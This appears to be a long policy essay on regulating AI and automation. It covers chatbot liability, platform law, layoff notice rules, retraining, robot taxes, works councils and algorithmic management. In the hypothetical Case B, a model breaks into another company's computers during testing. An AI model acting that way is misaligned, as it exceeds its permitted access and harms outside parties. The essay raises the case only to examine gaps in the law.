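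AI companies may soon face the same kind of negotiation. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October claim that it uses sycophancy and imitated emotion to keep people talking, and that it collects children's data without proper consent. Bernard and Hendrix note that both claims resemble the case against Meta. With Florida's suit, nine state courts will consider many of the same allegations in parallel, which gives OpenAI a strong reason to seek one national deal. A settlement could then set the main American rules for chatbots and children before Congress passes anything.

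Kaley needed the design argument to get around Section 230. Plaintiffs suing chatbot companies also need it, but their main obstacle is seldom Section 230 and may instead be the First Amendment, as in *Garcia*.

### Did legislators act too late?

Many legislators see social media as a warning. Instagram launched in 2010 and first faced a jury over addictive design in 2026, after a generation had grown up with it. Abiri warns that treating generative AI as wholly new could repeat the mistake that left social media and search engines unregulated for decades.

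There is decent evidence that social media did harm. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) compared American colleges that Facebook reached at different times between 2004 and 2006. After it arrived, students' mental health got worse relative to colleges that didn't have it yet. The decline was about a fifth as large as the usual effect of losing a job. Early Facebook had no infinite scroll, though, and for most of that period no news feed, so a law against those features would not have prevented this effect, and acting early would have helped only if legislators had known what to act against.

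The case for early immunity is that nobody in 1996 could have predicted which online services would be valuable. A liability rule strict enough to stop fake profiles on Grindr might also have prevented Wikipedia, and nobody would have noticed the loss. Large firms can pay for lawyers and moderators, so strict liability would mainly have hurt small firms and services that make no money.

I find this convincing for forums but much less so for chatbots. A forum can't control what strangers write, whereas a developer trains the model that produces every answer and can change its behaviour for all users at once. The developer can't read every conversation, but it can test the model on thousands of difficult ones before release. Chatbots have also grown enormously without any assurance that Section 230 covers them, so they evidently didn't need immunity to grow. The case for some protection is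 stronger for small developers and publishers of free models, because one lawsuit could bankrupt them.

The delay has also been shorter for AI. Section 230 was 25 years old when *Lemmon* opened a clear route around it for a dangerous feature, while ChatGPT was less than two years old when Sewell Setzer's mother sued Character.AI in October 2024. The main lesson may be the need to get evidence sooner. Much of what the juries learned about social media came from internal documents that the companies had to hand over in court. Regular audits and researcher access, as in the DSA, could produce some of that evidence years earlier, without requiring legislators to guess in advance which feature is harmful.

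### Cases A and E

In Case A, the teenager's suicide, Section 230 would probably protect a forum if a stranger had encouraged him there. It probably doesn't protect a company whose chatbot encouraged him, so the family can sue, but only after he has died.

Under the DSA, a designated service would have to look for the danger beforehand, because the law's list of systemic risks includes harm to children and to mental well-being. An auditor could ask how often the chatbot continues a conversation about suicide methods after a user says he is 15. But a small companion app may never reach the 45 million users needed for designation, even if it is more dangerous to each user than ChatGPT. Britain's approach is better here, because a service covered by the Online Safety Act has duties to children from the start.

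Immunity hardly matters in Case E, because a political slant is not a legal wrong and the company therefore faces no claim to be immune from. The DSA comes closer to covering this case than any other law so far, since harm to elections and public debate is one of its four groups of risk. The provider of a designated assistant would have to assess whether the assistant's answers sway an election, and act to reduce that effect if they do. In its 2024 election guidelines, the Commission already asks large platforms to reduce the risks from generative AI.

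This avoids some of the problems with a duty of balance, because no official has to rule on a particular answer. The company measures the slant, an auditor checks the measurement, and researchers can dispute it. Someone still has to decide how much slant is a risk to public debate, and the Commission, which can fine the company, is a political body. Britain's Act has no general duty about political slant. Its duty to treat different political opinions alike covers how the largest platforms moderate content, and would not require an assistant's own answers to be balanced.

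### Why cases B and F stay out of reach

Platform law covers services that people use. In Case B, the model breaks into another company's computers during a test, before it has any users. The developer can't claim Section 230 immunity, because the victim is complaining about a break-in, not about something another person published. But the lack of immunity doesn't create a duty, so the victim must find one in hacking law or negligence. The DSA and the Online Safety Act don't help the victim either, because an unreleased model is neither a platform nor a search engine.

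Case F, in which a developer automates its own research, is even further from what platform law covers. The developer may also run a designated chatbot, and its yearly assessment would then cover the chatbot's effects on users in Europe. It would not cover the models that write code and plan experiments inside the company, because they are not part of that service. An auditor could examine every public answer for a year without learning that the company had used its last model to do most of the work on the next one.

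## Layoff notice, retraining and taxes on automation

Product, speech and platform law do not help the people in Case C, whom a firm never hires because AI agents do its entry-level work. Governments have responded to job losses from machines mainly by requiring employers to give notice of layoffs and by paying for retraining. Hardly any country has tried taxing the machines, though the idea is old.

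### Sixty days' warning

Congress passed the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act in 1988, after a decade of factory closures. The Congressional Research Service's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act* explains that it covers private employers with at least 100 employees, not counting part-timers. They must give 60 days' notice before a plant closing in which at least 50 people lose their jobs, or before a layoff at one site of at least 500 people, or of at least 50 if they make up at least 33% of the staff there. An employer that gives no notice owes each worker up to 60 days' pay, but the workers have to sue for it because no agency enforces the Act. WARN doesn't limit how many people an employer may dismiss, or for what reason.

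The Act counts job losses at each site separately. A bank that replaced 40 clerks with AI agents at each of 20 branches would cut 800 jobs without having to give notice.

Case C escapes the Act for a different reason. Suppose an insurer employs 600 people at a claims office. If it dismisses 200 of them at once, that is just over 33%, so it owes 60 days' notice. Suppose instead that it stops filling vacancies, and 15% of the remaining staff leave each year. After three years the office has

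600 × 0.85³ ≈ 368 people.

About 230 jobs have gone, more than in the mass layoff, and the insurer never had to give notice. WARN applies only to an "employment loss", which, according to the text of the Act on GovInfo, excludes voluntary departures and retirements. Lowering the number of losses that triggers notice wouldn't change this. The insurer also couldn't notify the people it would have hired in the second year, because nobody knows who they are.

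Unemployment insurance has the same gap. It pays people who have recently earned wages, so a graduate who applies to 200 firms and gets no offer usually can't claim anything.

### Workers who were never hired

Case C may already be common. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that funds retraining, published a report on white-collar jobs. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the report found that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, about 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million it would have if the trend from 2005 to 2019 had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say that employers never hired the missing 1.5 million workers, rather than laying them off.

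The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The timing supports this. According to the Burning Glass Institute's *1 big thing* (2026), the core white-collar industries have been losing jobs since late 2022. ChatGPT had only just appeared then, so something else must have started the decline.

The evidence that AI is affecting jobs is clearer for entry-level work. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021. Across the whole economy it had hardly changed. Similarly, Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini (2025) found, using résumés and job postings from 285,000 American firms, that firms that had recruited staff to introduce generative AI then employed fewer juniors relative to other firms, mostly because they hired fewer rather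 than dismissed more. But firms that adopt AI early may differ from the rest in other ways.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark to official payroll records. They found no effect on earnings or hours, and could rule out an average change of more than about 1%. Their data end in 2024, before agents could do much office work. AI probably explains some of the American shortfall by now, but nobody can say how much.

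### What employers say about AI

New York was the first state to ask employers about automation when they announce layoffs. Its WARN Act requires 90 days' notice and applies to layoffs of as few as 25 people if they make up a third of the site's workforce, according to Gutstein and Uddin (2025), in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*. Since March 2025 the notice form has included a checkbox to indicate whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. An employer that ticks it must name the technology. In a little over a year, more than 160 companies filed notices and none ticked the box, according to the National Law Review.

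Companies are more open elsewhere about AI's role in job cuts. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) cites figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an outplacement firm that tracks announced job cuts. Employers gave AI as a reason for 142,393 cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, or 21% of the total, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025.

If automation had contributed to only one New York notice in 20, and employers had answered honestly and independently, the chance that all 160 would leave the box empty would be

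0.95^160 ≈ 0.0003.

So some of the employers were probably not being candid, or didn't think the question on the state form applied to them. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, says that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". Employers also have different incentives in the two places. Citing AI in a layoff announcement can please investors and make an ordinary cost cut look like progress, while ticking the box on the state form brings only bad publicity. The Challenger figures may therefore be too high, and New York's are almost certainly too low.

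California came close to a law that covered Case C. An early version of its bill SB 951, summarised in Legilist's *SB 951*, would have required firms to notify the state whenever they stopped hiring "directly and primarily" because of AI. According to an analysis from the California Legislature, the notice would have had to give the job functions involved, the type of AI and the company that made it, the reason for using it, and any new jobs that resulted. The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 is much narrower. It adds disclosures to layoff notices but leaves the thresholds, notice period and penalties unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. On hiring, it only requires the state to write a report by January 2028, according to a bill summary from CalMatters.

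New York's legislature passed a broader bill in June 2026 that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report every year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices (Post Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026)). Its sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it in late August, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

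| Measure | Status | What the employer discloses | Covers posts left unfilled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York layoff form | In use since March 2025 | Whether automation contributed, and which technology | No |
| Connecticut's AI act | In force since October 2026 | Whether a mass layoff is related to AI | No |
| California SB 951 | In force from July 2027 | Which job functions AI will take over | Only through one state report |
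| New York AI Labor Information Act | Passed in June 2026, unsigned in late August | Yearly account of AI's effect on hiring | Yes |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | AI's estimated share of the job losses, and any retraining offered first | No |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Introduced in both houses of Congress | AI-related layoffs, for a public federal report | Probably |

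The Great American AI Act would require 60 days' notice where AI was a "substantial factor" in a mass layoff, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes. The other federal proposal comes from Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley. Representative Sara Jacobs, who co-leads the House version, says its data would include "hiring shifts". Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) found in August that neither the Senate nor the House version had got beyond introduction.

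All these measures depend on an employer's account of its own motives. A firm that stops hiring can always blame weak demand. Facts that don't involve motives would be more reliable, such as how many people under 25 each firm hires in each occupation. States already receive quarterly wage records for nearly every employee, though most of these records omit occupation.

### Retraining since 1962

The Manpower Development and Training Act of 1962 paid for courses and living allowances. Its supporters meant it for experienced workers who had lost their jobs to automation. But the economy soon grew so fast that most of those workers found new jobs without help, and the programme turned to young and poor people. The economist Orley Ashenfelter later compared people who trained in 1964 with similar workers who had not. Soon after the course, the men who trained earned $150 to $500 a year more,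 but that gain had shrunk by perhaps half five years later. The women earned $300 to $600 a year more, and their gains lasted.

Congress also created a commission on automation in 1964. The commission concluded in 1966 that technology "eliminates jobs, not work", but nevertheless recommended a minimum income for families, two more years of free schooling and 500,000 public service jobs. Unemployment was below 4% by then, and Congress ignored most of these recommendations. A bill now before Congress would set up an Economy of the Future Commission to make recommendations on the economic effects of AI. Congress could ignore those too if unemployment is low when the commission reports, and if unemployment is already high, they could come too late.

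Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) gives the longest record of what happens when a government promises to help people who lose out from economic change. President Kennedy introduced it in 1962 to provide extra income support, free training and help with moving to workers who lost their jobs to imports. According to Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026), the government approved no applications in more than six years because workers had to prove that trade agreements were the major cause of their job loss. Congress loosened the test in 1974, and approvals reached nearly 700,000 in 1980. The Reagan administration then cut the allowances and rejected most applicants. The programme lapsed in 2022.

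Even when Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) worked as Congress intended, it reached few people. Imports from China may have eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006 the programme, which unions called "burial insurance", covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year began training.

### Two verdicts on the same programme

Evaluations disagree about whether TAA helped the people who received it. In a 2012 study for the Labor Department, the research firm Mathematica compared participants with other unemployed workers over four years. By the end, participants had nearly caught up in employment and earnings, but their total income over the period was lower because of the pay they lost while training. Mathematica put the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant. It warned that four years might be too short, that the period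 included the Great Recession, and that participants might have differed from other workers in ways the data didn't show.

The last problem is serious because people who sign up for long retraining may be those with the worst prospects. In 2018 the economist Benjamin Hyman avoided it by using differences among the Labor Department investigators assigned to applications. Some investigators approved far more applications from the same industry than others did, so whether a borderline group of workers got help depended partly on luck. Hyman compared lucky and unlucky workers in 20 years of census data and found that those who retrained earned about $50,000 more over ten years, although they gave up roughly $10,000 in income while training. The gains faded with time, but only in states where training was short.

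Hyman's study is more convincing on cause and effect, and it follows people long enough for the benefit to appear. Its result applies most directly to borderline cases, since a lenient investigator makes no difference to an application that everyone would approve. The two studies' findings are also partly consistent, because a trainee who has just caught up after four years may well be ahead after ten.

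The ten-year horizon is a problem because most of the benefit depends on employers wanting the new skill for years, and AI could learn it too. If the $50,000 came evenly, at $5,000 a year, a trainee would need two years in the new job to recover the $10,000. The actual gains came earlier, so the break-even point is probably sooner.

Wage insurance, another part of TAA, depended less on predicting the job market. It paid workers over 50 who took a lower-paid job up to $10,000 of the difference from their old pay. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and just below the age limit. They found that wage insurance raised the chance of being employed by 8% to 17% over the first two years, after which the effect faded. Total earnings rose by $18,000 over four years, and the extra tax revenue more than covered the programme's cost.

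### The new retraining plans

The content of the training also matters. Lawrence Katz and colleagues (2022) reviewed randomised trials of programmes that screen applicants and train them for particular employers in industries such as health care and information technology. The programmes raised earnings by 12% to 34%, much more than ordinary job training usually does. RAISE US also wants to connect schools more closely with employers. It started with more than $500 million and four states, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026).

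The $500 million is a lot of money for a charity but very little for the task. In McKinsey's report *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 11 million American workers (range 6 to 16 million) may have to change occupation over the next decade, which leaves about $45 for each of them. Only about one in seven could move with little or no retraining, and about 85% of the growing jobs require a credential.

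The bills in Congress are modest too. The AI Workforce Training Act would give employers a tax credit of 30% of the cost of AI training, up to $2,500 per employee per year. The credit would help people who already have a job. The Workforce of the Future Act would fund training in the industries that AI affects most.

Warner also proposed a transition fund in 2026. Its success would depend on steady funding and workable eligibility rules, two problems that TAA never solved. The Trade Act of 1974 created a trust fund that was supposed to grow with imports, but the government never implemented it. Equitable Growth suggests a similar fund for AI, perhaps financed by taxes on the companies that profit most. If eligibility required workers to prove that they lost their jobs because of AI, employers would hold the evidence, and no employer in New York has admitted that AI caused job losses. In Case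 C, no one would be eligible because there would be no former employee to apply.

President Nixon proposed replacing Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) with better benefits for everyone who loses a job, whatever the cause. That approach seems even more sensible for AI than it was for trade. It avoids disputes over why a job was lost, and it avoids giving a well-paid analyst more help than a cleaner just because software replaced the analyst. GovAI's *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* still proposes exploring a separate programme for automation that could expand with the number of people affected.

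### A tax code that favours machines

One argument for taxing automation is that the US already taxes labour more heavily than equipment and software. Employers and employees together pay payroll and income tax on wages. A company that buys equipment or software can often deduct the whole price at once, and if it borrows the money, it can also deduct the interest. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimated the effective US tax rate on labour at 25.5% to 33.5%. The rate on equipment and software was about 10% in the 2010s and about 5% after the 2017 tax reform. A 2025 law made the immediate deduction for equipment permanent.

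Suppose a worker would do a job for $60,000 after tax, and software that does it equally well costs $70,000 a year to provide. Treating the tax rates as shares of what the firm pays, at 30% on labour and 5% on software, the firm's costs are

worker: $60,000 ÷ 0.70 ≈ $85,700

software: $70,000 ÷ 0.95 ≈ $73,700.

The firm saves $12,000 by automating, even though society spends $70,000 to replace work that would have cost $60,000. With a 20% tax on both labour and software, the worker would cost the firm $75,000 and the software $87,500, so the firm would keep the worker.

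Acemoglu and his co-authors calculate that the best tax rates would be about 18% on labour and 27% on capital, and that adopting them would raise employment by about 4%. Many economists defend low taxes on investment because better equipment usually makes workers more productive and so raises their pay. The estimates fit machinery better than AI agents, because a firm that rents an agent by subscription deducts the fee as an ordinary expense, just as it deducts wages. Most of the agent's remaining tax advantage comes from the taxes on labour and from the AI company's write-offs for its data centres.

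### How high a robot tax should be

A result by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees (1971) suggests that a government shouldn't tax robots. It should let firms produce as cheaply as possible and then redistribute income through other taxes. But this assumes that the government can tax each kind of worker separately, and in practice tax offices see only incomes. If robots lower the wages of assembly workers and raise those of engineers, a tax on robots can narrow the gap more cheaply than income tax alone.

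In most models the best robot tax is small because taxing robots reduces output. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning estimate the best rate at between 1% and 3.7%. João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles find that a government should tax robots only until workers who are too far into their careers to change occupation have retired.

These models assume that machines do routine work and other work is safe, which no longer describes AI well. If agents mainly replaced highly paid programmers and lawyers, they would narrow the wage gap, and the same reasoning could support a subsidy instead of a tax. The models also assume that young people can train for work machines can't do.

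### South Korea and the proposals to tax AI use

South Korea's government reduced a tax break for automation equipment, which the press reported in 2017 as the world's first robot tax. Companies had been able to deduct 3% to 7% of their spending on this equipment from their tax bill, depending on their size. The change cut that rate by up to two percentage points for larger firms, which added at most $20,000 to the tax bill of a firm buying a $1 million robot. South Korea still has more industrial robots per factory worker than any other country.

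Newer proposals concern AI. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that about 3% of the revenue from each use of a model could go to the government for redistribution. The same year, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a robot tax on large corporations.

A 3% AI tax would replace little of the tax revenue lost to automation. Suppose a firm spends $80,000 a year on an employee, of which 30%, or $24,000, goes to the government. The firm then replaces her with an AI agent that costs $5,000 a year. The AI tax brings in $150. If the firm keeps the $75,000 it saves as profit, corporate tax at 21% brings in another $15,750. The government is still about $8,100 short, and the shortfall is much larger if competition forces the firm to pass the savings on to customers. For the agent to cost the firm as much as the employee, the tax would have to be $75,000, or 1,500% of the agent's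 price.

If AI displaces labour, the loss of tax revenue would be a serious problem for the United States, where income and payroll taxes provide most federal revenue. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood expect that governments would then rely more on consumption taxes, which don't depend on whether people or machines did the work.

### Definition, avoidance and lost growth

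A robot tax needs a definition of a robot. A welding arm clearly qualifies, but spreadsheets also replaced many clerks, and few people would tax them. AI use looks easier to measure because companies already bill by the token, but a flat tax per token would charge the same for a small, cheap model as for a frontier model. It also would not distinguish an agent that replaces a clerk from one that helps a doctor read scans. Amodei's proposal, a tax set as a share of revenue, avoids the first problem but not the second.

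The tax would also be easy to avoid. A firm could download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers, leaving no sale to tax. It could also rent an agent from a supplier abroad, and customs officers could not stop the agent's output at the border as they could an imported robot.

A tax on automation can also destroy the jobs it is supposed to save. Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka (2021) found that Spanish manufacturers that adopted robots raised output by 20% to 25% within four years and employment by about 10%, while firms that didn't adopt them lost jobs. If only one country taxes robots, its factories may lose business to foreign ones.

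Reducing taxes on labour would be simpler, because it requires no definition of a robot. From 2007 Sweden cut payroll tax for young workers, eventually by about half. Emmanuel Saez, Benjamin Schoefer and David Seim (2019) found that the cut raised young workers' employment rate by two to three percentage points. A similar cut would help with Case C, since it makes beginners cheaper to hire. It wouldn't save a job that an agent can do for $5,000, and the government would have to replace the lost revenue.

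### Local and gradual, or general and fast

WARN and TAA both suit job losses in which a factory closes in one town, its workers have skills that employers elsewhere no longer need, and the rest of the economy has jobs they could learn. Job losses from AI may not follow this pattern.

The *Remote Labor Index*, published by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, gives AI agents 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, design and video. It measures how often a client would find the result at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3%. A two-year design course that began when the index came out still has about ten months left.

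The index leaves out projects that require talking with a client or working in a team, so agents can't yet do as much as 41% of all remote jobs. Firms also need time to reorganise, which is one reason the employment figures have moved much less than the index. Still, most of the index's rise took about as long as a government needs to design a training programme and enrol the first students.

The number of workers affected would also strain these tools. If 11 million people changed occupation over ten years, about 1.1 million would do so each year, more than eight times as many as TAA covered during the surge in Chinese imports. If many occupations shrank at once, workers given 60 days' notice would have to look for work while other employers were cutting similar jobs.

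Programmes that don't depend on why someone is out of work, such as higher unemployment benefits and wage insurance at any age, would work better. Irwin and Brown describe a more ambitious proposal from Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, to use revenue from AI-driven productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. Sperling believes full employment helps workers more than cash payments do. Public jobs could help the graduate in Case C, whom WARN, TAA and unemployment insurance don't cover. The 1966 commission made a similar recommendation.

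### Outside Case C

Of the three traditions, only labour automation deals with lost wages and who gets the money that automation saves. An AI that was perfectly safe and never gave a bad answer would still cause both problems, perhaps faster, because more firms would trust it.

The law on job losses doesn't address cases A, B, D and E. A tax on AI use would fall equally on a recipe and on advice about planning an attack. In Case F, where a developer automates its own research, WARN would protect the researchers if the company dismissed enough of them at once, but it wouldn't regulate what the models build. A tax on revenue would even favour internal use, which brings in no sales. New York's yearly reports might help a little if the governor signs the bill, since a laboratory that had stopped hiring researchers because of AI would have to tell the state.

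## Bargaining over automation and rules for automated management

When automation leads to layoffs, the employer chooses the technology before workers receive notice. Some workers get a say earlier, through a union or a works council, an elected body that represents the staff of one workplace. In the United States, only about 6% of private-sector employees belong to a union. For everyone else, cities and states have started to write rules for software used to hire, rate and dismiss people.

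### Consent in Germany

German workplaces with at least five employees can elect a works council. Under the Works Constitution Act, the council's strongest power is a right of consent, which covers, among other things, the introduction of technical devices "designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees". Germany's Federal Labour Court interprets "designed" broadly. According to Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer?*, a device only has to be suitable for monitoring, whatever the employer wants it for. The law firm network Ius Laboris says that 80% of IT applications reveal something about their users' performance or behaviour. Most AI tools for staff keep a log, so most of them need the works council's consent.

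Suppose the insurer with 600 people in its claims office is in Cologne. It wants an AI system that drafts replies to customers and records how long each clerk takes.

1. The insurer must tell the works council about the plan, hand over the documents, and consult early enough for objections to change something.
2. The council can call in an expert at the insurer's expense. It normally has to show that it needs one, but for AI the Act takes the need for granted.
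3. The council negotiates the terms of its consent. It might ask that managers never see individual times and that the insurer delete the logs after 30 days.
4. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. Each side appoints the same number of members, and the labour court picks a neutral chair if they can't find one together. The chair sits out the first vote and breaks a tie in the second.
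5. If the insurer switches the system on without consent, the council can ask the labour court to stop it.

The council's veto depends on surveillance, though, and job losses alone don't trigger it. If the system did the clerks' work without keeping a record of them, the council couldn't block it, but could demand information, propose alternatives and insist on retraining. For a major change, it could also obtain a social plan, which usually means severance pay. In 2024 a Hamburg court found that an employer didn't need the council's consent to let staff use ChatGPT through their private accounts, because the employer couldn't see the logs.

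Employers' lawyers complain about the right anyway. Luther, a German law firm, writes that some works councils obstruct software on principle, and Covington's *Works council rights in AI implementation projects* (2026) warns of significant effects on project timelines. The best evidence on whether worker power deters investment concerns company boards. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining (2021) compared German companies founded just before and just after a 1994 reform that ended mandatory worker seats on the boards of new firms, and found that companies with worker seats invested more. However, a board seat gives workers less power than a veto over software, so a works council may still delay a project by several months.

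### Writers and dockworkers

American unions have to win such rights in a contract. They can strike for them, which the German Act forbids works councils to do.

Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days in 2023. Under the resulting contract, AI text doesn't count as a writer's work or as source material, so a studio can't generate a first draft and then pay a writer the lower fee for a rewrite. Studios must tell writers when material they provide is AI-generated, and can't force writers to use AI, according to The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract*. DLA Piper (2023) reports that the Writers Guild also kept the right to challenge the use of existing scripts as training data. A separate clause sets a minimum number of writers for many television series.

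The next contract, which runs from May 2026 to May 2030, keeps these terms and adds little. According to the WGA's own summary, a company must now give written notice if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system. The WGA can then ask to discuss the licence, including payment, but can't refuse it.

The dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts got much harder limits after a three-day strike in October 2024. USMX's *Master Contract*, named after the employers' alliance that signed it, bans fully automated terminals and equipment until September 2030, along with remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes. "Fully-automated" means "devoid of human interaction", so partial automation remains possible. An employer that wants it must go through a procedure before buying anything. Local negotiations can take 120 days, a joint committee then has 30 days to settle what is left, and the dispute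 must reach an arbitrator within another 30:

120 + 30 + 30 = 180 days,

plus the arbitration itself. The union can demand an audit of any new technology. A terminal that broke the rules pays $10,000 a day, and if it refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may withhold labour. The second threat is the serious one, since $10,000 is small change for a container port.

The contract also contains something close to an automation tax, which Congress has never passed. When containers replaced loose cargo, the union negotiated a royalty on every ton that its members no longer packed or unpacked by hand. Three such royalties, from 1960, 1971 and 1977, still apply at $1 a ton each, so a container with 15 tons of cargo brings in $45. Two top up dockworkers' wages and the third pays for their health care, but none of the money goes to people who would have become dockworkers without containers.

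Both contracts leave out most of the people the technology affects. The dockworkers' deal covers 24,000 employees at 14 ports, according to FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*. It doesn't apply on the West Coast, where driverless trucks and cranes already run a terminal in Long Beach (Labor Notes, *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*). The writers' contract binds the studios that signed it but not AI companies, and it doesn't cover novelists or most video game writers. The dockworkers did better partly because port work is harder to move elsewhere than scriptwriting.

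### New York City's audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An independent auditor must calculate each year how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give a simple example. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's impact ratio is

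0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80.

Federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio well below 0.8 and keep using the tool.

Very few employers publish a ratio. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. The law applies only if the software's output replaces human judgment, overrules it or outweighs every other criterion, so one firm may need an audit when another using the same model does not. Each employer decides whether its own use meets those conditions.

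Nearly all the published ratios in that study exceeded 0.8, but a firm with a bad ratio has good reason not to publish it. The audit could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, while the city's fine for a single violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. Gerchick and her co-authors examined all 116 audits they could find and showed that missing data could also hide a problem. Suppose another 20 applicants in their example had left the question about sex blank, and all were women whom the tool rejected. Counting them would lower the women's selection rate to 40 out of 120 and their impact ratio to 0.67.

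Enforcement relies on complaints, and rejected applicants seldom know that software was involved. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), when state auditors tested the system in 2025, 75% of their test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department. That department had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 in the same set. The department has since agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations.

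### Dismissal by software

Most newer rules concern decisions about people who already have work.

| Rule | Duty | Trigger | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Yearly bias audit, published summary, notice to candidates | Software that largely decides who is hired or promoted | City fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day; no private lawsuit |
| Illinois Human Rights Act, as amended from January 2026 | Notice that the employer uses AI; no discriminatory use | AI in hiring, promotion, discipline and similar decisions | Discrimination complaint to the state, then a lawsuit |
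| EU Platform Work Directive | Only a human may suspend or dismiss; consultation before the system changes | Work through an app or other digital platform | Human review of the decision; penalties under national law |
| California's SB 7 (vetoed in October 2025) | No discipline or dismissal by software alone; notice to workers | Automated decisions about staff | $500 per violation |
| California's privacy rules, from January 2027 | Notice, explanation, and usually an opt-out or a human appeal | Software that replaces human judgment in major decisions, including dismissal | Action by the privacy agency or the attorney general |

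The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) goes furthest. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that about 43 million people in the EU work through platforms. The directive presumes that they are employees if the platform controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Platforms must also explain how their software evaluates workers and give them a private channel in which to organise. The directive's chapter on algorithmic management limits the personal data that such software may process.

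Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write all this into national law, but only four met the deadline (Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). These were Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania (Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). Eight of the others, including Germany, had not published a draft.

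Mistaken dismissals seem to be common. Simet and Bacciarelli, who campaign for the directive, cite a survey of platform workers in Texas in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. The company later cleared nearly half of those workers, which would be roughly one in seven of everyone surveyed. Older European law can already make such dismissals expensive. In August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems.

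Requiring human review works only if the reviewer has time to think. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court found that the human review behind Uber's deactivation of several drivers had been little more than symbolic. California's SB 7 would have required the reviewer to look at evidence other than the software's output when an employer relied mainly on software. Governor Newsom vetoed it because he thought its restrictions were too broad, and he objected that businesses would have to give notice even of harmless tools. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 7, introduced a revised bill, SB 947, in 2026.

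The No Robot Bosses Act, introduced in Congress by Senator Edward Markey, would forbid employers to rely predominantly on automated systems in decisions about workers. According to Steptoe, it would also require the systems' developers to test them before deployment and assess their effects afterwards. The bill had not advanced further by August 2026.

### How far these rules reach

Workers notice things that regulators don't. If the clinic had needed its nurses' consent before it put a chatbot on the advice line, they would probably have asked for a nurse to check the doses. They could have asked before the first patient was hurt, whereas product liability applies only after an injury. Another of Markey's bills would protect health workers who overrule an AI's advice.

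This protection depends on already having a job. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues (2021) studied industrial robots in Germany from 1994 to 2014 and found that the robots did not raise incumbent workers' risk of losing their jobs. The fall in factory jobs came entirely from fewer openings for young people. This is an example of Case C in a country with unusually strong worker representation, although we can't tell from the study how much works councils contributed.

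Minimum staffing rules are an exception. The dockworkers' contract requires at least one operator for each new yard crane while trucks and ships are both being served, so when an operator retires, the port has to hire another. A rule like this would have stopped the insurer from shrinking its claims office by attrition, but employers strongly resist such rules because they would also have kept the insurer from saving any money.

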